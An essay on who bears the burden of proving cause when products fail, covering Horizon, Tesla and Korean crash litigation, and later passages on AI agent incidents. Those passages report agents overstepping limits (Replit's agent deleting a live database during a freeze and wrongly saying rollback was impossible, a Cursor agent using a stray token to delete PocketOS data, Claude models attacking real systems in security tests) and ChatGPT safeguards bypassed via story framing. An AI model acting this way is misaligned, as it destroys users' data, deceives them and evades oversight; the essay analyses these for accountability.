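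Pedal-misapplication mitigation looks for an accelerator press that makes no sense, such as full power towards a wall. Tesla's version activated in about 13 percent of the crashes for which NHTSA reviewed logs. It did little good, mainly because the original version could not handle turns, and in most of the crashes the driver had turned the steering wheel by at least 180 degrees.

The 13 percent figure does not measure how often the system works, because NHTSA was reviewing crashes, and a car that cut its power in time to avoid one would not normally have been included. To measure the benefit, someone would have to count successful activations as well, or compare crash rates in similar cars with and without the software.

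Regulators have begun to set standards for such systems. UN Regulation No. 175, on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error, entered into force on June 23, 2025, and the United Nations treaty record lists 59 parties. It covers cars with automatic transmissions. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'* cites British crash data in which seven out of eight pedal errors involved automatics, even though most cars on British roads have long been manuals. An amended version of the regulation took effect on January 11, 2026. It extends the rule to light goods vehicles and adds test scenarios, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Entry into force* (2026).

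The regulation sets a common test for the system, and each country decides whether to require carmakers to install it. Japan, where a growing share of drivers are over 75, has decided to require it in new automatic cars from September 2028, and in imported ones a year later. In the Japanese test, the car stands 1 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle and the tester presses the accelerator to the floor. The car must either avoid the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 kilometres per hour, and at least 30 percent slower than it would without the system.

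A car that passes this test could still have hit the pillar in Atlanta, because that driver was already moving and turning when she pressed the accelerator. Extending the protection to such cases is harder, because software that can override the accelerator in more situations will more often cut power when a driver needs to move, for instance to get off a railway crossing. Carmakers and regulators are now studying where to set the limit. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 175* lists papers for a proposed global rule, including Canadian track research, an analysis of Korean crashes and a plan for a driving-simulator experiment.

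## Who has to prove the cause, and who holds the evidence?

In most product lawsuits, the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. She must first produce enough evidence for the court to consider her claim, then persuade it that her account is more likely true than not. The second requirement decides a case only when the evidence is almost evenly balanced. Many more claims fail at the first, because someone with no log, video or access to the code may have no evidence to produce.

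When nobody knows what caused a crash, the result of a court case depends on who has to prove the cause. In the 99 Tesla crashes for which NHTSA had no data, nobody has shown whether the car failed or the driver pressed the wrong pedal. If one of those drivers sues Tesla, she will probably lose, because she has the burden of proof. If a prosecutor charges her with reckless driving on the same evidence, the court should acquit her, because the burden is then on the prosecutor.

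The maker usually holds the evidence that could establish the cause. It has the code or can get it from a supplier, it hears about other users' problems, and many products send it their logs. The user may not know which records exist. Michael Barr's team could read Toyota's code only because people were suing the company.

### Horizon and the missing money

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the computer company Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. When a branch held less cash than Horizon calculated, the Post Office usually made the subpostmaster pay the difference, and the software had no option for disputing the figure. The Post Office also prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters, in cases that it had investigated itself and in which it was the supposed victim.

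The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900 convictions based on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the 11 years before. The average rose from about 8 a year to more than 50. In many cases, the only evidence of a loss was Horizon's own figure. The Post Office could have taken the rise as a sign that Horizon was catching thieves whom the old accounts had missed, but if subpostmasters had stolen the money, investigators should often have been able to find where it went.

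Some of the software's faults looked like user error. In October 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, transferred £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. The screen did not move on, so she kept pressing Enter. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which made her appear to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found 112 such duplications over five years. The false shortfall would not have occurred without her extra key presses, but it also would not have occurred if the program had recorded the transfer only once.

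Fujitsu's engineers kept a database of known faults, the Known Error Log. When about 550 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, it resisted disclosing the log, arguing that the log was irrelevant and not under its control. Fujitsu's staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, although the Post Office had said for years that nobody could alter those accounts remotely. So even an entry under a subpostmaster's name did not prove that she had made it.

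Mr Justice Fraser decided the technical questions in the *Horizon Issues* judgment of December 16, 2019. He found that bugs could create false shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so on many occasions, and that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". His findings mainly concerned general causation, because he was not deciding what had caused each claimant's shortfall.

When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, it did not need to decide whether Horizon had caused each defendant's shortfall either. It ruled that the Post Office had made fair trials impossible by failing to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems, and had in effect made defendants prove that no money was missing. The court upheld three other convictions because Horizon evidence was not essential to them. In May 2024 Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales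 and Northern Ireland as a group. That probably cleared a few guilty people, but reviewing hundreds of cases one by one would have left many innocent people waiting for years.

The argument continues over Capture, an older accounting program that the Post Office distributed on floppy disks. In a House of Lords debate in March 2026, Lord Beamish complained that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal, although the defendant had died and her elderly husband was still waiting for an answer (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The dispute was still going on in June (Flinders, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, 2026).

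### The presumption that computers work

Soon after Horizon arrived, computer evidence became easier to use in English courts. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required prosecutors to show that a computer was operating properly before a court could rely on its output. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed dropping this requirement. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office was among the prosecuting organisations the Commission consulted. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999. Courts then applied the common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

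Section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters. In 1993 the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for a shop's tills, so a Post Office or Fujitsu employee could probably have vouched for Horizon. But the presumption made the subpostmasters' position worse, because defendants now had to produce evidence of a fault before the prosecution had to prove anything about the computer. As Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, they were unlikely to find any without access to the system. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) argues that appropriate disclosure is central to the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights.

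The presumption also encourages the statistical mistake of assuming that a shortfall is probably real because the computer is rarely wrong. Suppose 13,000 branches each drew up one account a month for 16 years, or about 2.5 million accounts, and Horizon created a serious false shortfall in one of every 5,000, a rate invented for this example. It would be right 99.98 percent of the time and still produce about 500 false shortfalls. If subpostmasters were convicted of real thefts at the old rate of about 8 a year, only about 130 shortfalls would come from theft, and nearly four out of five shortfalls would be false. A court therefore needs to know how often a *shortfall* is false, which is very different from how often the accounts are.

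The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on reform between January and April 2025. In the March 2026 debate, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption. Under her amendment, a court could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it or could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after the minister, Baroness Levitt, indicated that the government would deal with the problem through court rules.

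The main objection to abolition is that almost all prosecutions now use some computer evidence, so proving every system reliable would cause long delays. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, replied that France, Germany and India have stricter requirements and their criminal courts still function. His comparison makes the objection less convincing, though it does not show how strictly judges in those countries apply the requirements. Chakrabarti's amendment would also have avoided much of the delay by exempting unchallenged evidence.

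In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people could contest a system's output without proper access to the system. New rules on challenging evidence will help defendants little unless they also cover disclosure. Rules for criminal courts would not directly help in civil disputes. In September 2026 the ministry still listed its call for evidence only as closed, and the presumption appears to remain in force.

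American federal courts may move in the other direction. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Committee Report* (2025) sets out a proposed Rule 707 for machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. Output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it would have to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. The committee reviewed the proposal again in May 2026. The rule might cover a program that reconstructs a crash, but probably not ordinary accounting records like Horizon's, because reporting a branch balance does not normally require an expert.

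### The Gangneung crash

In December 2022 a woman in Gangneung, South Korea, was driving her 12-year-old grandson, Lee Do-hyun, in a 2018 SsangYong Tivoli Air. The car hit another vehicle, then sped on with a loud noise for about 30 seconds before it crashed, killing the boy. The family blamed the car's electronics and sued the maker, now called KG Mobility.

The event data recorder showed the accelerator fully pressed and the brake off for the last five seconds. It held nothing from the first 25 seconds, so it could not show how the runaway began. Pedal error explains a 30-second event less well than a short one, since Richard Schmidt's account of pedal error covers events of up to about 12 seconds. But an electronic fault would also have to last the full 30 seconds, and if the grandmother was braking, the recorder would have to be wrong about both the brake and the accelerator.

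The family therefore disputed the recorder's data, which showed the car speeding up only from about 110 to 116 kilometres per hour during five seconds of supposedly full acceleration. On April 19, 2024, at the family's request, testers drove the same model on the road where the crash happened. The Asia Business Daily's *Mismatch with Manufacturer's Shift Pattern* reports that a court-appointed expert supervised the test, police controlled the traffic and KG Mobility supplied a diagnostic device for the transmission. The test car gained speed faster than the recorder showed for the crashed car, and its gear changes did not match the maker's design data. The family concluded that pedal error was impossible. KG Mobility rejected the results, according to Daum's *KG Mobility refutes results of re-enactment test*.

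The mismatch in speed is a good reason to question the recorder, but it is not clear evidence that the electronics were at fault. A fully open throttle should have made the car accelerate equally hard whether the computer or the driver's foot opened it, so something must have held the car back or limited its power. It could have been damage from the first collision, a different gear or the driver's braking. Braking would support the family's case, but it should also have turned on the brake lights, which street cameras might show.

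In May 2025 the court ruled against the family, who were seeking 920 million won (about $650,000). The Asia Business Daily's *First On-Site Driving Reenactment and Testimony from ECU Expert in Korea* reports that the judges thought the grandmother had more likely pressed the accelerator by mistake. The boy's father immediately said he would appeal. In 2023 the police had decided not to recommend charges against her because they did not think the evidence established her guilt. The two decisions are compatible because a criminal conviction needs stronger proof than a civil ruling.

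South Korean courts presume that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm if the claimant proves three things: she was using the product normally, the harm came from something under the maker's exclusive control, and such harm does not ordinarily happen without a defect. This presumption gives little help in sudden acceleration cases, because to prove normal use, a driver has to show that she did not press the wrong pedal, which is the point in dispute.

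The boy's father wants the law to make carmakers prove the cause, as The Asia Business Daily's *Need to Amend the Law* reports, and lawmakers have proposed bills to shift the burden of proof. A shift would matter most when records are missing or a court cannot decide. It might not have changed this ruling, because the judges found pedal error more likely. Besides this change, the family would need better access to the maker's technical records, or a longer recording of what the driver and the car did.

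South Korean courts have also disagreed about drivers' criminal responsibility. In another fatal crash, a trial court acquitted a driver because the car might have accelerated on its own, but an appeal court in Daejeon blamed the driver and imposed a suspended one-year prison sentence, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Sudden Acceleration Fatal Accident First Trial Acquittal Overturned*.

### The lost file in *Benavides v. Tesla*

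In *Benavides*, where a jury put a third of the responsibility on Tesla, the plaintiffs spent years trying to get a record of the crash. Electrek (2025), whose account is hostile to Tesla, reconstructs the dispute from the trial transcript. Within about three minutes of the crash in April 2019, the car packed its sensor video, recorder data and other records into one file, sent it to Tesla and deleted its own copy. Tesla's server automatically confirmed receipt, according to The Spokesman-Review, but Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find the data.

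The car's Autopilot computer still held traces of the file. Deleting a file often just marks its space as free, so the contents can survive until something overwrites them. The plaintiffs' lawyers took a forensic copy of the computer's memory to a hacker known as greentheonly. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025) quotes a *Washington Post* report that he found the key data within minutes. Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs accidents, examined the data and testified about it for the plaintiffs.

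The recovered data made the plaintiffs' case about the design much more specific. Electrek reports that the map data marked the area as a restricted zone for Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, but the system stayed on. The hacker also used the data to make a video of what he said Autopilot had detected. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* reports that the video showed the system plotting a path through the parked vehicle. George McGee still had a part in the crash, but the data supports the argument that Tesla could have restricted where Autopilot worked.

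Tesla said it had lost the data rather than hidden it, and its lawyer called the company's data handling "clumsy". Deleting the car's copy after an upload could be a routine way to save space. The loss of Tesla's own copy is harder to explain, although a badly organised archive could be the reason. The jury heard about the dispute but did not have to decide whether Tesla had concealed the file, so neither the verdict nor the punitive damages mean the jury found that it did.

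American courts have rules for when a party loses electronic evidence it should have kept. If the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the evidence and nobody can restore or replace it, a judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the party only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. The recovered file helped the *Benavides* plaintiffs more than these rules did. Without the file, they would have had to prove Tesla's intent as well as what the car did.

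### The new European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers the burden of proof and access to evidence. Makers are liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, as Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*. The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud-based programs, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Makers also remain responsible for defects caused by their updates.

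A claimant who wants a maker's evidence first has to present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate, and to present it in an understandable form. The maker can also ask the claimant for evidence. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the court makes certain presumptions in her favour.

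| What the claimant or the court establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose evidence as ordered | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
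| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, for instance because the technology is complex, and a defect or a causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. In a case like the Atlanta driveway crash, the directive would help the driver obtain the log, but the log would defeat her claim. The directive might make more difference in a case like Jean Bookout's. Barr showed that a dead software task could hold the throttle open. The system was also extremely complex, and no recorder showed how Bookout had used the pedals. She would still have to persuade the court that a fault was "likely". The directive gives no percentage for "likely", so courts in different countries may set different thresholds.

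The rules apply to products that makers put on the market on or after December 9, 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a correction to the original text made clear that products marketed on that day are covered. Older cars and programs generally stay under the old law, so the first important judgments are probably years away.

Each member state must also write the rules into its own law by December 9. In June 2026 only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a country misses the deadline, claimants there normally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although judges must try to interpret existing national law in line with it. The directive covers only harm to individuals. A person could claim for private files that a program destroyed, but a company that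 lost its customer database would have to rely on a contract or another law.

### When makers have to keep logs

A court can order a maker to disclose only records that exist. The EU's AI Act therefore requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace how the systems worked and spot risks. Providers (which develop the systems or sell them under their own name) and deployers (which use them professionally) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

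The EU has postponed these duties through an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the duties now start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, they start on August 2, 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that both providers and deployers get the extra time.

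Even then, the rules will leave large gaps. They do not apply directly to cars, which have separate approval rules, or to every AI agent. An agent that edits a company's code, for example, is not high-risk merely because it can delete files. Six months is also short compared with the more than six years between the crash and the verdict in *Benavides*. A user who suspects a fault should therefore promptly ask the maker in writing to preserve the log.

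### What makers could lose, and some compromises

Makers have good reasons to resist open access. Source code can reveal trade secrets to competitors and security flaws to attackers. A car's log can show where its owner has been, and its video can show bystanders. An AI agent's trace may contain emails or customer records. A maker can use these concerns as an excuse to withhold everything, but a court can often address them by limiting disclosure to the minutes around the failure and having other people's details removed.

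Makers also fear paying for their users' mistakes. Suppose 100 crashes each have a 30 percent chance of a software cause, and there is no further evidence. If drivers have to prove a defect on the balance of probabilities, all 100 lose, including the 30 or so whom the software harmed. If a court treats 30 percent as enough to presume a software cause and the maker cannot rebut the presumption, the maker pays in all 100, including about 70 that drivers caused. That money ultimately comes from other customers or the maker's owners.

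The best argument for a presumption against the maker is that it encourages makers to keep better records. A missing log usually helps the maker when users have to prove everything, but if the maker has to explain the failure, a good log can save it from paying for a user's mistake. This argument is strongest where the maker could have recorded the missing facts cheaply, and much weaker where the user destroyed the evidence or no reasonable recorder would have captured it.

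A protective order lets a court limit who sees confidential material, where they see it and what they may do with it. Named experts might read code on a computer with no internet connection and take away only a few printed pages. This protects trade secrets while letting the claimant's experts look for faults. But their findings may also remain secret, as Barr's full report has, so the next injured user has to start again. A court could reduce this problem by publishing a summary of the safety findings without the code.

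Courts can also appoint a neutral expert, as in the Gangneung case. Such an expert has less reason to favour either side but may still depend on the maker's tools and explanations, so both sides need to be able to check the work. In the Horizon litigation, the two sides' experts agreed on many of the bugs once they could study Fujitsu's records. They might have found those bugs years earlier if the Post Office had disclosed the error log to the people it was prosecuting.

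Owners can sometimes get data without suing anyone. A 2015 US law gives a car's owner or lessee ownership of the data in its event data recorder, but it does not cover the longer logs that a carmaker collects. The Star's *Your Tesla could explain why it crashed* (2020) describes how hard owners found it to get Autopilot data. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products a broader right to the data they generate, with protection for trade secrets. A maker could go further and automatically send the owner a copy of the file after every crash, so that both sides would have the same evidence before either knew whose case it supported.

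## What have users and makers claimed when AI systems did damage?

Most public disputes about damage by AI agents have never reached a court. A user posts an account on social media, the maker replies there or on its blog, and the trace usually stays private. Makers have responded in different ways. For example, Replit accepted the fault at once, while Amazon blamed user error.

### Replit's code freeze

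In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for founders of software companies called SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs programs from typed requests. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without his permission. More than a week into the project, he found that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

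Lemkin posted screenshots of the conversation on X. In them, the agent acknowledged the freeze, called the deletion a "catastrophic error in judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked" when a query came back empty. It also told him that he could not recover the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state, but he tried this and it worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and promised a refund and a postmortem. The company did not blame the user. It began separating each app's development database from its live one, and announced a mode in which the agent could plan and chat without changing anything.

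These repairs are better evidence of the cause than the apology is. The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and the agent could still write to the live database during it. Lemkin complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze. The damage would not have happened if the model had followed the instruction or if the harness had blocked the command. Replit had built the harness and chosen the model, so it could hardly blame anyone else.

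Lemkin could have kept his own copy of the data, but he had given the right instruction more than once. It is still unclear why the agent issued the deletion command. The public evidence was his posts and screenshots, which mostly show what the agent wrote afterwards. Without the full trace, outsiders can't check whether an empty query came before the deletion, let alone caused it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

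PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using. The company's founder, Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

By that account, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password, and found one in an unrelated file. It used the token to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, and Railway's system deleted the storage volume in nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could find was three months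 old, so on Saturday morning customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's reply in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab accepts this outline and adds details about the token and the deletion command. Together, the two posts describe how every part of the system contributed.

| Part | What it contributed | Who controlled it |
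|---|---|---|
| Model | Chose deletion as a way to fix a credential problem, without asking | Anthropic |
| Harness | Ran the command | Cursor, and PocketOS through its settings |
| Credential | Gave access to the whole account, although PocketOS had created it to manage web domains | Railway designed it, PocketOS created and stored it |
| Host interface | Carried out the deletion at once, with no confirmation and no undo | Railway |
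| Customer | Left the token where the agent could read it, and had no recent backup outside Railway | PocketOS |

The deletion would not have happened if any of the first four causes had been absent, and the customer's choices made it both possible and more damaging. Railway and Crane agree about the model's role. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and Abdelwahab writes that the agent decided on it as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

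The harness has the least public evidence. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from altering or destroying production systems. Neither post explains whether those guardrails were on, whether they covered a web request sent from the command line, or whether PocketOS had allowed the agent to run such commands without approval. Crane also notes that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to stop the agent from changing anything until the user approves. The bug is evidence that Cursor's restrictions can fail, but not that they failed here. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but its report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), includes no answer from either.

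Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that nobody could restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers tokens for an account, a workspace or a project, and that a project token can be limited to one environment. Crane was therefore wrong about environments. If the agent had found a token limited to staging, Railway should have refused to delete a production volume. But Abdelwahab does not claim that any of these tokens, which limit where the holder can act, also limit which operations the holder can perform. Railway apparently did not offer a token that could only manage domains, which is what PocketOS needed.

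Abdelwahab also concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. PocketOS's choice of token was therefore a design-induced error.

Railway already knew how the deletion command behaved, which is its most awkward problem. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but there was no such period when a program sent the same command directly. Another customer had lost a volume this way on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as documented. Yet when Crane reported PocketOS's loss, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, answered that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". The warning in the documentation counts somewhat against a customer who writes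 a program to delete volumes, but much less against one who never meant to use the command and whose agent found it unprompted.

Cooper later told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had received a token with full permissions and called an old endpoint (an address where Railway's system accepts commands) that lacked the delay. His account may be accurate, but he named the customer and the model first and Railway's own gap last. Railway closed the gap within days, so deletions through that endpoint now also wait 48 hours.

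The damage was smaller than Crane had first reported. Railway had copies stored elsewhere, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. According to Leib, Cooper's team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Nobody has explained the delay before that. Crane praised Cooper for acting "the moment he found out", but in his first post Crane had quoted Cooper's reply to the alarm and complained that Railway still had no answer about recovery after more than 30 hours.

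Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and put off discussing the model's responsibility. He didn't list his own company, PocketOS, but wrote that it would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. That is a fair excuse for the choice of token but a weaker one for leaving any working credential where an agent could reach it.

### "User error" at Amazon

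Amazon was both maker and user in its dispute, because it makes the coding agent Kiro and employs the engineers who were using it. In December 2025, a service of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), went down for 13 hours in part of mainland China. According to Hart (2026), *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, unnamed employees told the *Financial Times* that engineers had been using Kiro and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

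Amazon published a rebuttal the same day, which GeekWire called unusually pointed. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon blamed "user error — specifically misconfigured access controls — not AI", as quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. It called Kiro's involvement a coincidence and stressed that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, as The Decoder (2026) reports. It also argued that misconfigured access can cause trouble with any developer tool, "AI-powered or not", in a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026).

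"User error" here could mean a mistake by the engineer who ran Kiro or by whoever set that engineer's permissions. Kiro was acting with those permissions, which were wider than anyone had expected. But they only allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and nothing in Amazon's public statements suggests that the engineer asked it to. The deletion depended on both the excessive access and Kiro's choice of how to use it, and "user error" covers only the access.

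Reports differ on what should have stopped the deletion. Hart writes that two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that Amazon made peer review mandatory only after the incidents. Both could be right if a second approval was customary but the engineer's permissions allowed Kiro to proceed without it. In that case, the human error was leaving out a safeguard that was needed because the agent might make such a deletion.

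Amazon is right that the same thing could happen with "any developer tool." But whether Kiro's involvement was a coincidence depends on error rates, as the question about pedal layouts did. Suppose, using invented rates, that engineers with too much access wrongly delete an environment once in 10,000 tasks and agents with the same access do so once in 1,000. Then nine out of ten deletions by agents would not have happened if an engineer had done the work by hand. If the two rates were equal, Amazon would be right to call Kiro's involvement a coincidence. Amazon presumably has the records to compare the rates, but it has not published a comparison.

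The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) mentions a company target for 80 percent of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, which favours Amazon's side. When nearly all developers use these tools, the tools will be involved in many outages they did not cause, so involvement alone is weak evidence. But the employees described more than involvement, saying that the agent itself chose the deletion.

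The access log may not settle this either. If an agent uses an engineer's credentials, the log can record the actions of both under one name. The subpostmasters had a similar problem with Horizon's records.

Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, and blaming a user protects the product by shifting blame to employees who can't easily respond in public. Some of the employees who spoke to the newspaper doubted that AI tools were useful for most of their work. The internal postmortem would be better evidence than either account, but Amazon has not released it.

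The two sides also disagree about whether there was a second outage. Three employees told the newspaper that Amazon Q Developer, an older AI tool, had contributed to an earlier outage. Amazon replied that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". Both statements might be true if the incident happened elsewhere in Amazon or customers never noticed it. No public document shows which side is right.

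In March 2026 the argument extended to Amazon's shop. Its website and app failed for some customers, and more than 22,000 of them reported problems to an outage tracker. Amazon attributed the failure to "a software code deployment". Days later the company held a mandatory meeting about several outages. Fortune (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that internal briefs and emails described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", related to "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors.

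These documents don't contradict the public statement. Code written with an AI tool's help is deployed like any other code, so "a software code deployment" describes how the fault reached customers but not who or what introduced it. The phrases quoted from the documents also don't tie the shop's outage to AI, since they describe a trend over several months. They still deserve some weight, because Amazon wrote them for engineers who had to prevent the next outage, not for customers or investors. At the least, some people inside the company thought AI assistance was worth listing as a factor, only weeks after Amazon had publicly called AI's involvement in the December outage a coincidence.

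### Anthropic finds fault with its own models

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. It found a fourth incident in August. The tests required a model to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic was both the maker and the user of the models, and its partner Irregular had built the test environments. The instructions stated that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also describes the access as unintentional.

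Anthropic at first mostly blamed the set-up for three incidents in which models received false information and treated real systems as part of a cybersecurity exercise. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend.

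In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic revised its explanation. It still called the misconfiguration the proximate cause and thought proper isolation would have prevented every incident, but it also found two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

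The company based this largely on Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. It showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from that incident separately, and they judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model clearly reached that conclusion in about 1 percent of the steps in its written reasoning. This comparison is less damning than it looks because the copies had not gone through an exercise that began by stating there was no internet access. A person who has been told that something is a drill will also explain away signs that it isn't.

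A second experiment answers that objection better. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the recorded incident and added clearer signs that the systems were real. At one of these points, the model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. If the false instructions had been the whole explanation, evidence against them should have changed what the model did as well as what it wrote. The model abandoned its original route only when Anthropic stated unambiguously that the target was live on the public internet.

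The model also misbehaved without the misconfiguration. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left internet access on when it tested Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. These tests, like Anthropic's own, ran without the safeguards that normally block such behaviour in released products.

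Two newer models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. They took a severely harmful action in 31 and 33 percent of runs, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5. By the comparison used earlier for car designs, about three fifths of Mythos 5's harmful runs would not have happened with either newer model. This estimate is rough because the program running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models could sometimes tell that they were in a simulation.

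Anthropic traced part of the problem to its own choices, although it found no definitive root cause. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found the version without these exercises much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake that probably made the model behave worse.

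The set-up also contributed, because no instruction had told the models which systems were off limits. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope just before a harmful step, Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of reruns, and in none without it. When three steps separated the reminder from the harmful step, it stopped in only 40 percent. Stating the limits once, at the start of a job that runs for hours, may therefore give an operator little protection.

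The September assessment is more credible than the July one, partly because it went against Anthropic's interest. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier claims about what the models had believed, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. But it was still investigating itself, and few outsiders have the same access to the models. It published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access for its own investigation.

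### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued its maker, OpenAI, in a San Francisco court that August. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him harmful information. In October, they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had weakened its rules for conversations about suicide before releasing the model he used.

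OpenAI denied causing his death. In its November 2025 answer to the court, it argued that his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. Its terms of use required people under 18 to have a parent's consent, and prohibited using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk long before he used it.

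The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this response disturbing. He objected that OpenAI was accusing the boy of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". According to the complaint, the boy got past some of the safeguards by presenting his questions as research for a story, which the family alleges ChatGPT had suggested. If they can prove this, ChatGPT partly caused the breach of the terms.

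A breach of terms is weak evidence of what caused the death. It is relevant to what the user and the company had agreed, and perhaps to who was to blame. A rule against using a chatbot for self-harm also suggests that the company knew some people would try. That matters in California, where misuse generally excuses a maker completely only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Even if the misuse was foreseeable, a jury can reduce damages for the user's share of the fault.

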